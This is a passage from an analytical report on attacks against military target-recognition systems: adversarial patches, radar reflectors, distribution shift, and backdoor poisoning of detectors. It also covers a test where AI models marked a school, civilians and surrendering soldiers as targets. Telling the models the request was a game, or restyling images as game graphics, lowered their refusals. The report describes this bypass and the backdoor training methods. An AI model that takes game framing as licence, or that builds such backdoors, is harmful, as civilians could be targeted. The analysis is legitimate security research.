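Researchers at RAND tested patches under harder conditions, and two publications describe the trial. One is the report Zhang and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, which also includes the secrecy experiment discussed earlier. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details and a harsher assessment.

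The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the California desert, among cabins, sheds and Joshua trees, while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. They recorded 22 video sequences, most from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some, the drone descended towards the Jeep. The bright sun caused glare, and the Jeep raised dust and passed behind trees.

Hartnett and colleagues targeted Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They adapted one copy to xView, a public collection of satellite pictures, another to aerial pictures of cars, and a third to drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. None had learned "Jeep" as a category, and only the Humvee pictures resembled the test site. The team chose this mismatch partly because they think many armies will use detectors on scenes that differ from the training pictures.

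They first pasted the patches into pictures digitally. The table shows the results for the larger of two patch sizes. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector draws a box around, here counting up to 100 boxes per picture.

| Detector's training pictures | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, computed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (xView) | 5% | 3% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
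| Cars from aircraft | 45% | 27% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| Humvee from a drone | 71% | 71% | 2% | 77% | 73% |

Zhang and colleagues say that detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. That is correct when measured by mAP, but it suggests that the patches hid more objects than they did. Only the detector for cars seen from aircraft lost nearly all of its objects. The satellite detector had found little to begin with, and the Humvee detector still drew boxes around almost as many Humvees as before. Its mAP fell because the patch filled the picture with false detections. If 30 false boxes score higher than the one on the real Humvee, only 1 of the top 31 boxes is right. The real box may then fall below an operator's threshold or be hard to find among the false alarms, but it is still in the detector's output.

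The team then printed the patches, using four-foot squares of matte paper for the main ones. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Zhang and colleagues report that patches confused the detectors when the drone flew low. In their example from 100 feet, two detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the effect disappeared because the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly.

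Hartnett and colleagues write that they couldn't find "a single frame" in which a printed patch worked as intended. The patch was meant to produce false detections on itself and suppress real ones nearby, so the two accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep into two boxes doesn't count as the intended effect. Both describe the same trial, so neither is independent evidence for the other, and neither gives a count of frames. The team also didn't try random posters outdoors, so a four-foot square of any colour might split the Jeep's box too.

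Some checks narrow down why the patches failed. Printing hadn't destroyed the pattern, because close-up phone pictures of the printed patches produced many false detections. The desert background wasn't the obstacle either, since patches that the team pasted digitally into the desert video also worked. But in one satellite picture, shrinking either the patch or the whole picture to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect.

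Hartnett and colleagues therefore suspect that scale is the cause. Their small patch was 160 pixels wide, which is 48 metres on the ground in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. The poster was 1.2 metres wide, about one-fortieth of that. Flying a drone low makes up for some of this difference, but the patch's size in the image changes by far more than a tenth as the drone climbs or descends.

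The attackers could have prepared better, because they hardly used the simulated views that are meant to make a patch robust. They computed only one patch over a range of sizes, from half to double, and it didn't noticeably improve the results. Du and colleagues varied size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and their patches still had an effect at 40 and 60 metres (about 130 and 200 feet). The 100-foot limit therefore applies to RAND's patches and camera, not to printed patterns in general.

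### The football field

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields against distant sensors. They don't show a calculation, but the dimensions in the technical paper are similar. An American football field measures about 110 by 49 metres. In the satellite pictures, the small digital patch represented a square 48 metres wide and the large one a square 96 metres wide.

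The viewing angle makes the attacker's task even harder. The RAND report gives, as a plausible wartime case, an aircraft at 25,000 feet viewing a target about 250 kilometres away. At that angle, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.03, so a 1.2-metre poster on a car roof would appear less than 4 centimetres deep. A football field seen from one end would appear little more than 3 metres deep. A printed patch would not work for a moving vehicle under this kind of surveillance, whatever detector the other side uses.

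RAND's patches were meant to disturb a whole scene, whereas those that Adhikari and colleagues tested only had to suppress the object underneath. For a parked plane whose bounding box is 30 metres wide, their larger patch would be 6 metres wide, and a satellite camera directly overhead would record it as 20 pixels across. That is much smaller than a football field, and Zhang and colleagues concede that large patches are feasible for targets that seldom move. Only an outdoor test can show whether a printed patch 20 pixels across would hide a real plane.

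### Evidence since the Jeep trial

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the outdoor results of Du and colleagues' 2021 trial, so it should not be counted as a second outdoor success. It reports that printed roof patches left between 20 and 75 percent of a car's detection score at heights of 40 to 60 metres. The caption of its table of printed results cites Du and colleagues, every figure in the table matches theirs, and the totals of 2,126 and 5,225 video frames are also the same.

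Their on-screen results are new. They again attacked YOLOv3, which they acknowledge isn't the most recent detector, and placed the patches in pictures of the side street.

| Placement | mAP, random pattern | mAP, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Around the car | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| On both sides of the car | 39.65% | 10.85% |

Without any patch, mAP was 56.22 percent. On the roof, the computed pattern lowered it by 50 points and a random pattern lowered it by 36. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns caused most of the damage. This holds for their other measure, the average fall in detection scores, which was 73 percent for the computed roof patch and 29 percent for the random one, but not for mAP on the roof. An attacker who wanted only to disrupt this detector could have achieved much of the effect with an arbitrary colourful sheet and no knowledge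 of the model.

Woo and Lee's conclusion about weather also depends on the choice of measure. Du and colleagues had found, to their surprise, that adding simulated rain, snow and fog when computing patches made them less effective, even in pictures with simulated weather. Woo and Lee report the same, and the fall in detection scores supports them in all six of their comparisons. But in all six, the patches computed with weather lowered mAP more than those computed without it. The benefit of preparing patches for weather is therefore best treated as unsettled. Simulated weather with no patch at all lowered mAP from 56.22 to 34.15 percent.

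Du et al. and Woo and Lee both assumed an attacker who knows the detector's weights. An enemy would more likely have to rely on patterns transferring from one detector to another, and the evidence on that is mixed. Du et al. cite work in which patterns that hid people from YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3, while Adhikari et al. cite a case in which patterns computed for YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN.

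In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that patterns placed around an uncovered target had powerful effects in real scenes and transferred well between different aerial detectors. If this holds up, it removes one of the main obstacles for an attacker. But it seems at odds with the side-street results, where ground strips based on the same idea lost much of their effect outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest, without having tested it, that a pattern on the ground depends on its exact position relative to the car, whereas one on the roof moves with the car.

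Outdoor trials have been rare, although the subject has thousands of papers. In 2023, *CBA*, which presents another attack that works through the background, described physical attacks on aerial detection as "somewhat scarce". Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* that they knew of only one such attack that had been carried out, by Du and colleagues. They had evidently missed the RAND trial and the claim by Lian and colleagues, so their count is unreliable, though it suggests how little attention the few trials received.

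Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, studied attacks that had to be practical for the people who use the vehicle. They limited the number of colours, replaced fine detail with coarse blocks and kept the windows clear. In computer-generated pictures, these limits made painted patterns less effective. Changing the vehicle's shape as well restored the effect to about the level of an unrestricted pattern, but somebody would have to build and drive the altered vehicle. Overall, they found that attacks were less effective when they were easier to carry out.

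### Radar and heat

Paint has little effect on synthetic aperture radar, which records echoes rather than colours, so an attacker has to change the echo. The simplest device is a corner reflector, three metal faces at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one about a foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, the same as a metal sphere about 25 metres across. A reflector can therefore work at sizes too small for a printed patch to be effective.

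They tested the idea in simulation, using a public dataset of real radar images of ten types of military vehicle placed on real radar backgrounds. A detector trained to find each vehicle and name its type reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57 percent. When they added the computed echo of a reflector to the centre of each vehicle, mAP fell to 32 percent. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, mAP returned to 56 percent.

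Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide something. The defender can learn to recognise vehicles despite them, and an analyst can infer from a cluster of bright points that something man-made is probably there and worth a closer look. They add that an enemy with a suitable transmitter could insert false echoes that deceive both people and software, and so would have no reason to fool only the software. They judge that machine recognition doesn't make radar imaging easier to attack in practice.

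The simulation supports a weaker conclusion, because the recovery to 56 percent applies to a reflector in the position for which the team had retrained the detector. They didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining also helps only after the defender has noticed the trick. And mAP falls both when a detector misses a vehicle and when it names the wrong type, so the 32 percent figure doesn't show how many vehicles were missed and how many were misclassified. Misclassification may be the more dangerous error for an army worried about friendly fire.

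A trial with real reflectors, imaged by a real radar from several directions, would be far better evidence. The result would count against RAND's conclusion if vehicles stayed hidden from a detector whose makers had prepared for reflectors in general but not for that arrangement, and a trained analyst saw nothing unusual in the image.

The RAND study covered cameras, radar and intercepted speech, but not infrared. A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, so two inks that look very different in daylight can look the same in its images. An attacker would have to change the surface's temperature or how well it radiates heat, and both depend on the weather, the time of day and whether the engine has been running. The success in the side street and the failure in the desert are poor guides to how such an attack would perform.

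### Whether attacks that hide objects matter less than the research implies

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implies, because they require a lot of knowledge about the detector, are hard to carry out, and often work less well than cheaper tricks. When they repeated published attacks, many worked but some didn't, and they suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

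This conclusion is convincing for vehicles that satellites or high-flying aircraft watch from far away, and it depends more on the geometry than on the single trial with the Jeep. A detector can't respond to a pattern the camera hasn't recorded. Video also gives the detector many frames in which to find the vehicle, and a printed patch does nothing against a second sensor such as radar.

That argument is much less convincing for small drones at low height. At 40 metres, printed roof patches cut a car's detection score by at least two-thirds, and drones that lock onto a target during the final approach come closer than that. However, the patch grows quickly in the picture as the drone approaches, and a pattern may work at only some of those sizes, which helps those defending the drone's software. Neither trial settles how a well-prepared patch would do against an attacking drone. Du and colleagues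 filmed from fixed heights. RAND's drone did descend towards the Jeep, but the team had barely prepared its patches for changes of scale.

RAND's argument about cheaper tricks is reasonable but untested. Hartnett and colleagues write that an adversarial patch deserves attention only if it works at least as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys, and that they didn't make the comparison. The random patterns in the other studies are a crude substitute for that comparison, but they support RAND's argument by showing that covering part of a vehicle with anything colourful considerably worsens these detectors' performance. Large parked aircraft are the most likely exception, because a net big enough to cover one is cumbersome and may still show the outline.

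The conclusion doesn't extend to deception, meaning attempts to make a detector report something that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues left deception out because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred to exclude it. The desert trial offers some evidence, since RAND's patches were of a kind that produces false detections and Hartnett and colleagues saw none on the printed ones. But creating a false target is easier than hiding a moving Jeep, because a painted roof or field can be as large as the sensor requires and doesn't have to move. Making a friendly truck look hostile is harder still, because the detector must give it one particular wrong label. Neither RAND nor Du and colleagues computed a patch for that purpose.

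## Recognition errors that nobody engineered

Detectors also fail when no opponent has altered the scene. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated rain, snow and fog alone lowered the detector's mAP by 22 points.

Errors from distribution shift are probably much more common than engineered ones, because they require no motive and no access to the model. Public evidence about them in military systems is still limited, and consists mostly of rounded figures and anecdotes that officials have passed on to writers.

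### How a change of scene lowers accuracy

An accuracy figure is an average over the conditions in the test. If a condition $c$ makes up a share $p(c)$ of the pictures, and the model is right on a share $a(c)$ of those, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_c p(c)\, a(c)$$

Suppose a detector finds 60 percent of tanks on bare ground and 30 percent in snow. If one test picture in ten shows snow, the detector scores 57 percent, and nobody who reads that score would suspect a problem with snow. In a winter campaign where nine pictures in ten show snow, the same detector scores 33 percent because the mix of pictures has changed.

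The problem is worse when a condition never occurred in the test. A team that tested only in summer hasn't measured $a(c)$ for snow and can't infer it from good results on grass and sand.

Snow hides a vehicle's colour and texture, softens its outline and covers the ground around it. The season also changes the height of the sun, and so the length of shadows. A new sensor can change the images in ways that are harder to notice. A tank hull 7 metres long covers about 23 pixels in a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, but only 14 in one with 50-centimetre pixels. In the sharper picture, 14 pixels would be the length of a small car. Software can enlarge the coarser picture to correct the size, but it can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

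### Familiar objects in unusual poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* by Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) is the standard demonstration that a change of pose can be enough to cause a recognition error. They used a program to rotate three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in all directions, and ran the resulting pictures through Inception-v3, a photograph classifier from Google. It recognised the objects in their usual positions but mislabelled 97 percent of the poses overall. It labelled one pose of the school bus "punching bag" with almost complete confidence. It also mislabelled some real photographs, including one of an overturned bus, which it labelled "snowplow".

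Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, AlexNet also misclassified 99.9 percent and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 percent. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of images, failed on 75.5 percent. Computed perturbations rarely transfer that well between networks. The networks probably shared these errors because people photograph buses upright, so they had all learned from the same narrow range of poses.

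The 97 percent figure counts all rotations equally, including ones that are rare on the road, such as an upside-down bus, so it doesn't measure the error rate in traffic. It was also measured on networks that are now old. But a drone diving at a steep angle, or a truck thrown on its side by an explosion, can produce views that are rare in photograph collections. An army that wants its detector to handle such views has to collect or simulate them for training.

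### Satellite pictures from later years and other regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests that measure a more ordinary kind of shift, based on changes that occur in real use. In one test, a classifier sorts satellite pictures into 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained it on pictures taken before 2013 and tested it on pictures from 2016 onwards.

It was right 59.7 percent of the time on new pictures from the earlier years and 53.0 percent of the time on the later ones, a loss that many users might accept. But the researchers also calculated accuracy by region, and in Africa, the worst region, it was only 32.3 percent.

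Some regions may simply be harder to classify, so the researchers also trained a classifier on a mixture that included pictures from the later years. Its accuracy in its worst region was 48.6 percent. The comparison suggests that the shift caused about 16 points of the loss, and that even a classifier with suitable training pictures would have done poorly there.

These pictures show buildings and fields, so the numbers don't apply to a detector of military vehicles. But the pattern is relevant because an army usually fights in one region at a time. Its analysts would get the 32 percent, even if the developer had correctly reported 53.

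### Tanks in the snow

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system are those for Maven, reported in Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30 percent or less.

These numbers are more relevant than benchmark results because they concern a system that the American military used, but they are hard to interpret. The share of tanks correctly identified doesn't distinguish tanks that the software missed from tanks that it labelled "truck", and it leaves out false alarms. A detector that finds 60 of 100 tanks might also draw 5 false "tank" boxes or 500, and those false boxes could lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle. The 84 percent figure for soldiers also doesn't show how well they do with snowy pictures,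 which are harder for people too.

The figures are more than two years old, and Maven's developers have presumably retrained its models since then. NGA's claim about matching human performance doesn't show whether Maven has closed the 24-point gap, because it could be true of aircraft on a sunny runway even if tanks in snow remain a problem. Useful newer figures would come from testing the software and trained analysts on the same pictures, with results for snow reported separately and false alarms counted.

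### A missile recogniser at a new angle

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, describes a 2021 Air Force case with a clearer cause. It draws on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target recogniser was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time.

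According to Simpson, the software was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time, so the figure describes the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate that later fell. This makes the case more worrying, because rejecting detections with low confidence scores would have caught few of the errors. If the scores of 100 detections average 0.9, at most 20 can be below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then let through at least 55 of the 75 wrong detections.

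Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That is reasonable, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the failure. The 25 percent is also one general's rounded figure for an experimental program. The case is good evidence that a change of sensor can ruin a recogniser's accuracy without lowering its confidence, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

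### Marines under a cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS tells a now widely repeated story that he heard from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people, with a group of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected.

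All eight Marines evaded the detection system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box as they moved, giggling all the way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as one. A human guard would have noticed the moving, laughing box. The system had been trained to recognise people walking, and these Marines didn't look like the people it was trained on.

The Marines changed the scene on purpose, so by a strict definition their tricks were attacks. But they computed nothing and didn't need the model's weights. They guessed what the training pictures had in common and did something different. Their case therefore falls between engineered attacks and errors that nobody engineered. It also supports RAND's suspicion that an opponent can often do without adversarial patches because simpler tricks work.

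The story is still a second-hand account of one afternoon's contest with one prototype. The Marines had also watched the engineers train the system for days, which an enemy could not do. All eight errors were failures to detect somebody, so the story provides no evidence about false targets.

### Fourteen models and one school

More recent evidence concerns vision-language models, which, unlike ordinary detectors, learn from a broad mixture of pictures and text. Anyone with an account can ask one in plain words to find military targets. The Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, and language models, adopted later, helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026).

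In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked 14 such models to do that. They work for Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and whose customers include parts of the US government. Two of the three tests used mostly computer-generated scenes of the war in Ukraine. The third used real satellite pictures of Minab in southern Iran, where an American strike in February 2026 hit a primary school next to a military compound.

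IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes the satellite test. The researchers used public pictures from 2024 and 2025, which show a wall between the school and the compound. They asked for military targets as coordinates or boxes, and sometimes allowed only three targets. A response counted against the model if a box covered the school building or a point fell inside its outline.

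Each model had 32 trials, according to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV. The researchers then repeated the test and told the models it was a game. The table shows how often seven of the models marked the school. Its percentages come from *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu.

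| Model | Company | Plain request | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0% | 28% |

Each response accounts for about 3 percentage points. Opus 5.5's change, from 22 responses to 23, and DeepSeek's small improvement are each a difference of one response. A model that scored zero might still mark the school occasionally. If it did so 9 percent of the time, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of never marking the school in 32 trials.

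All the trials concerned one school. They can show that a model often marks this building, but more trials of the same school would not show how often it would mark schools in general. This school is also unusually difficult to classify because it stands beside real military buildings. A model that relies heavily on surroundings, as networks that have learned shortcuts do, could easily mistake the school for part of the compound.

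### Willingness and recognition in one number

Before a model can mark the school, it has to agree to mark anything. The published rate is therefore a product of two others:

$$P(\text{school}) = P(\text{any target}) \times P(\text{school} \mid \text{any target})$$

The first factor mainly reflects the model's willingness to mark targets. The second is closer to recognition, because it measures how often the school was among the targets when the model marked any.

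According to a second report from NDTV, Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 percent of its satellite responses. No whole number of responses out of 32 gives 92 percent, so this figure must cover a different set of trials, but it allows a rough estimate. Dividing 0.69 by 0.92 gives 0.75, so Opus 5.5 marked the school in about three-quarters of the responses in which it marked anything.

The plain result gives no such estimate for OpenAI's models. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that they mostly refused or returned empty lists when asked plainly about drone pictures, and that GPT-6 Astra marked a target in only 6 percent of responses. If Astra was equally reluctant with the satellite pictures, it marked targets in about two of its 32 responses, so its zero is almost no evidence of whether it can tell a school from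 a barracks.

The game version is more informative because it made these models much more likely to mark targets. Astra marked the school in 9 of 32 trials and Sol in 13. On the drone pictures, the claim that it was a game raised the share of responses with any target to 92 percent for Astra and 90 percent for Sol. If those rates also held for the satellite pictures, the second factor would be about 0.31 for Astra and 0.45 for Sol, compared with 0.75 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models would then be better at leaving the school alone, but by much less than a comparison of 69 percent with zero suggests.

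This estimate uses a number from another test, and telling Astra that the request was for a game may have changed more than its willingness to help. In many games, any building can hold enemies, and marking a school has no consequences. These figures don't show how often Astra would mark the school if it took the request seriously and agreed to help.

Anthropic's models show how strongly the first factor can affect the result. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of satellite responses, so it can't have marked the school in more than 6 percent of them. Opus 5.5 may recognise buildings better than Opus 4.5 did and still mark the school far more often, because it answers the request. Jaff and Ozerov connect the change with the new constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026. They say it dropped the earlier version's emphasis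 on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else changes between two versions of a model. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent.

The second factor also reflects more than recognition. A model may mistake the school for a barracks, or it may recognise the school and mark it anyway because it stands next to a compound. The scoring also treats one large box around the compound and everything beside it as a hit on the school, the same as a small box around the school alone. Requests limited to three targets provide stronger evidence of a real mistake, since the model has less reason to include a doubtful building.

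### Other attempts to separate the two

In *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, Penn informally tested recognition by asking five older models whether they saw any military or police activity in imagery of the school site, without mentioning targets. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a military site, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus did not.

The order fits the Vals results, with a Claude model wrong and an OpenAI model right, and reluctance to pick targets is unlikely to explain it. But this is weak evidence because it comes from a single picture and a leading question. If the picture included part of the compound, reporting military activity would be correct. Qwen also identified the exact site, so it may have answered from what it had read about the place rather than from the shapes of the buildings.

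Vals's second test instead measures whether models keep reporting people after being shown the results of a strike. The models looked at pictures from an observer drone and reported whether people were visible. After each positive report, the next picture showed the same place after a strike, with bodies on the ground. A model that reported a person had recognised the picture correctly, and the danger was that it kept reporting, although Bloomberg's account describes this as continuing to identify civilians as military targets. According to Albeu, Astra stopped in the 7th round, Sol in the 9th and Opus 5.5 in the 18th, while five other models completed all of the more than 30 rounds.

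For a drone-targeting test, Jaff and Ozerov built a three-dimensional battlefield with soldiers, villages and ambulances, placed almost 200 camera views in it, and asked Opus 5.5 to draw boxes around military targets. It drew at least one box in 71 percent of responses. As IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* points out, that figure alone isn't an error rate, because a box around a tank counts the same as a box around a medic.

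The results for individual pictures are more damaging. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. To exclude such a soldier, a model has to detect his raised hands, interpret them as surrender and apply the rule that he is no longer a lawful target. A wrong box doesn't show which step failed. Better cameras might help a model detect the hands, but they wouldn't help with the other two steps.

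Someone could also alter pictures to change whether a model agrees to answer questions about them. When the researchers restyled the survey pictures to look like game graphics, Opus 5.5's refusal rate fell from about 90 percent to about 20 percent. Like an adversarial example, the restyling was a deliberate change to the input, but it affected whether the model would answer and not necessarily what it recognized in the pictures.

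Vision-language models are still too slow to steer an attacking drone, so Jaff and Ozerov worry more about indirect use. According to Albeu, they warn that someone could use such a model to label large amounts of video and then train a small, fast detector on the labels. If the large model often marks ambulances as targets, the detector will learn to do the same. If the large model also labelled the test set, the test would count those errors as correct.

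### The companies' replies

Anthropic's spokesperson called the results "not acceptable" and said the examples clearly broke the company's rules. The company bans users for such conduct and had begun work on further safeguards before the report came out. It also said today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings.

OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national security purposes, and that it is preparing updates to cover drones and their software. Google said its models aren't designed for these purposes and its rules forbid autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to NDTV, xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report but said it was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence.

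Anthropic and Vals AI describe the test in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic's spokesperson said it assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real military operation. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy and presents its work as a study of whether models are willing to take part. Both are partly right about the school, because a model marks it only if it is willing to answer and misidentifies the building.

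The promised safeguards mostly concern whether a model answers requests for targets. A filter that blocked every such request would reduce Opus 5.5's rate for the school from 69 percent to zero without making the model any better at telling a school from a barracks. That ability matters when a company allows a customer to do such work. The Pentagon has access to versions made for government use, which Vals could not test. A version that refuses less often will need better recognition to be as safe.

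## How friendly forces come to be marked as hostile

A detector that wrongly marks a school or an ambulance as hostile endangers people outside the army that uses it, and the same kind of error can endanger that army's own soldiers. Research on engineered attacks is less useful for understanding the danger to soldiers, because most of it studies attackers who want to hide something.

### Whose vehicle the attacker can change

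An enemy who wants to hide their own tank can paint it, photograph it from every angle and try the result on a substitute detector. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies an attacker with this advantage against radar recognition. The attacker uses knowledge of their own vehicles to generate artificial radar images, trains a substitute model on them and uses that model to compute the perturbation.

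In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen used a commercial wargame to explore what such an attack might do in battle. One side sent a reconnaissance drone and F-35 fighters against the other side's airfield. Without a disguise, the drone found the airfield within a second, and the attack succeeded in about 6 minutes without losses. When the defenders disguised the airfield, detection took 358 seconds, and the attackers lost four aircraft and gave up after about 31 minutes.

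Chen replaced the drone's full ability to recognise the airfield with a random value between 10 and 90 percent of it, and didn't test a real pattern on a real detector. The result shows how much an attacker could lose from slow identification, but not whether any pattern would slow identification that much. Even though the game favoured the disguise, it didn't make the attackers fire on their own side.

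It is difficult for an enemy to get a friendly truck marked as hostile. The enemy doesn't own the truck and usually can't touch it before the battle. They also have to make the system produce one particular label, "hostile", while a weapon that can act on it is nearby. They could try several ways around these obstacles, or wait for the system to make a mistake on its own.

| Route | What the enemy needs | Best public evidence |
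|---|---|---|
| Altering the surroundings | Access to ground that friendly vehicles will use | Wrong labels in edited images; outdoors, only lower detection scores |
| Copying friendly markings | Paint or panels, and a look at the markings | A proposal |
| Poisoning the training data | Access to the data or the training, and a trigger on the friendly vehicle | Chosen wrong labels for everyday objects and satellite scenes |
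| Entering the image feed | Access to the network or data link | Chosen wrong descriptions of stored satellite images |
| Waiting for an ordinary error | Nothing | Many recognition errors, but few public figures on friendly vehicles |

### Changing the ground around a vehicle

Recognition models respond to an object's surroundings as well as to the object. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that the clutter around a target in a radar image noticeably influences the label, and exploits this by slightly warping the image, but an enemy can't warp an actual field in the same way.

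The closest outdoor evidence for cameras is the trial in which Du and colleagues laid printed strips around parked cars. The strips lowered the detection scores but didn't produce a false label chosen in advance. Producing one for a moving vehicle would be harder. A 7-metre truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes about 1.2 seconds to drive completely across a 10-metre painted strip. Software that requires the same label over several seconds of video would probably ignore the error.

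Even if the detector labels the truck correctly, an enemy pattern could make it report a rocket launcher beside the truck, and a strike on that false launcher could hit the truck. RAND's patches produced false detections like this on screen but not in the desert. An ordinary decoy launcher would be a simpler way to attempt this, and it might fool people too.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can reach a model before the army uses it can train a backdoor into it. They add a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training pictures and change their labels. The finished model labels pictures without the trigger normally, so it passes ordinary tests, but it gives the wrong label when the trigger appears.

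Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022), in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*, tested backdoor attacks on networks trained on satellite images. The attacks succeeded between 0 and 100 percent of the time, depending largely on which classes the attacker wanted to confuse. A high success rate for one pair of classes is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could make a network label a friendly truck as an enemy launcher.

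According to Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, the trigger in that study was a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, which is easy to notice. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would represent a square 7.5 metres wide, larger than the roof of most trucks. Dräger and colleagues made a less visible trigger by splitting each picture into a coarse part, with its broad areas of light and colour, and a fine part with the details. They mixed only the coarse part with that of a trigger image:

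$$x'_{\text{coarse}} = 0.6\, x_{\text{coarse}} + 0.4\, \tilde{x}_{\text{coarse}}$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}$ is the trigger image. Adding the original details back produces a picture that looks almost unchanged. The researchers altered 30 percent of the training pictures this way and changed each one's label to the next class on the list.

On a collection of American land-use pictures, a ResNet18 classifier trained this way correctly labelled 93.8 percent of normal pictures, compared with 95.7 percent for an untouched classifier. The classifier trained this way mislabelled 88.8 percent of the pictures with the trigger. When the researchers used the white square instead, it mislabelled only 45.1 percent of the pictures with the square, and its accuracy on normal pictures fell to 83.7 percent.

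An enemy would find it hard to reproduce these conditions. Poisoning 30 percent of a secret collection requires extraordinary access. The trigger covers the whole picture, so the attacker would also have to edit images when the army used the model. The success rate counts every wrong label, including any that the blending would have caused in an unpoisoned classifier. However, *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers that merge with the background of an aerial or satellite picture and produce a label of the attacker's choice.

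Detectors are closer to the military case. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on three detectors, using photographs of everyday objects. With an earlier method that changed only the training data, the detectors almost always gave the attacker's label to objects with the trigger, but they often drew another box on the same object with the correct label.

To remove the correct label, Dunnett and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They added a penalty to the detector's loss for each box that overlapped an object with the trigger:

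$$-\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right]$$

In this formula, $z$ is the detector's internal score for the correct label, $\tau$ is a limit the attacker sets, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score 5 points below the limit adds only 0.007 to the loss, while a score 5 points above it adds about 5. Training therefore pushes the correct label's score down whenever the trigger is present.

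| Detector | Attacker's label appears, changed data only | Correct label also remains | Attacker's label appears, changed training | Correct label also remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99% | 76% | 99% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99% | 45% | 99% | 3% |
| DINO | 99% | 58% | 97% | 2% |

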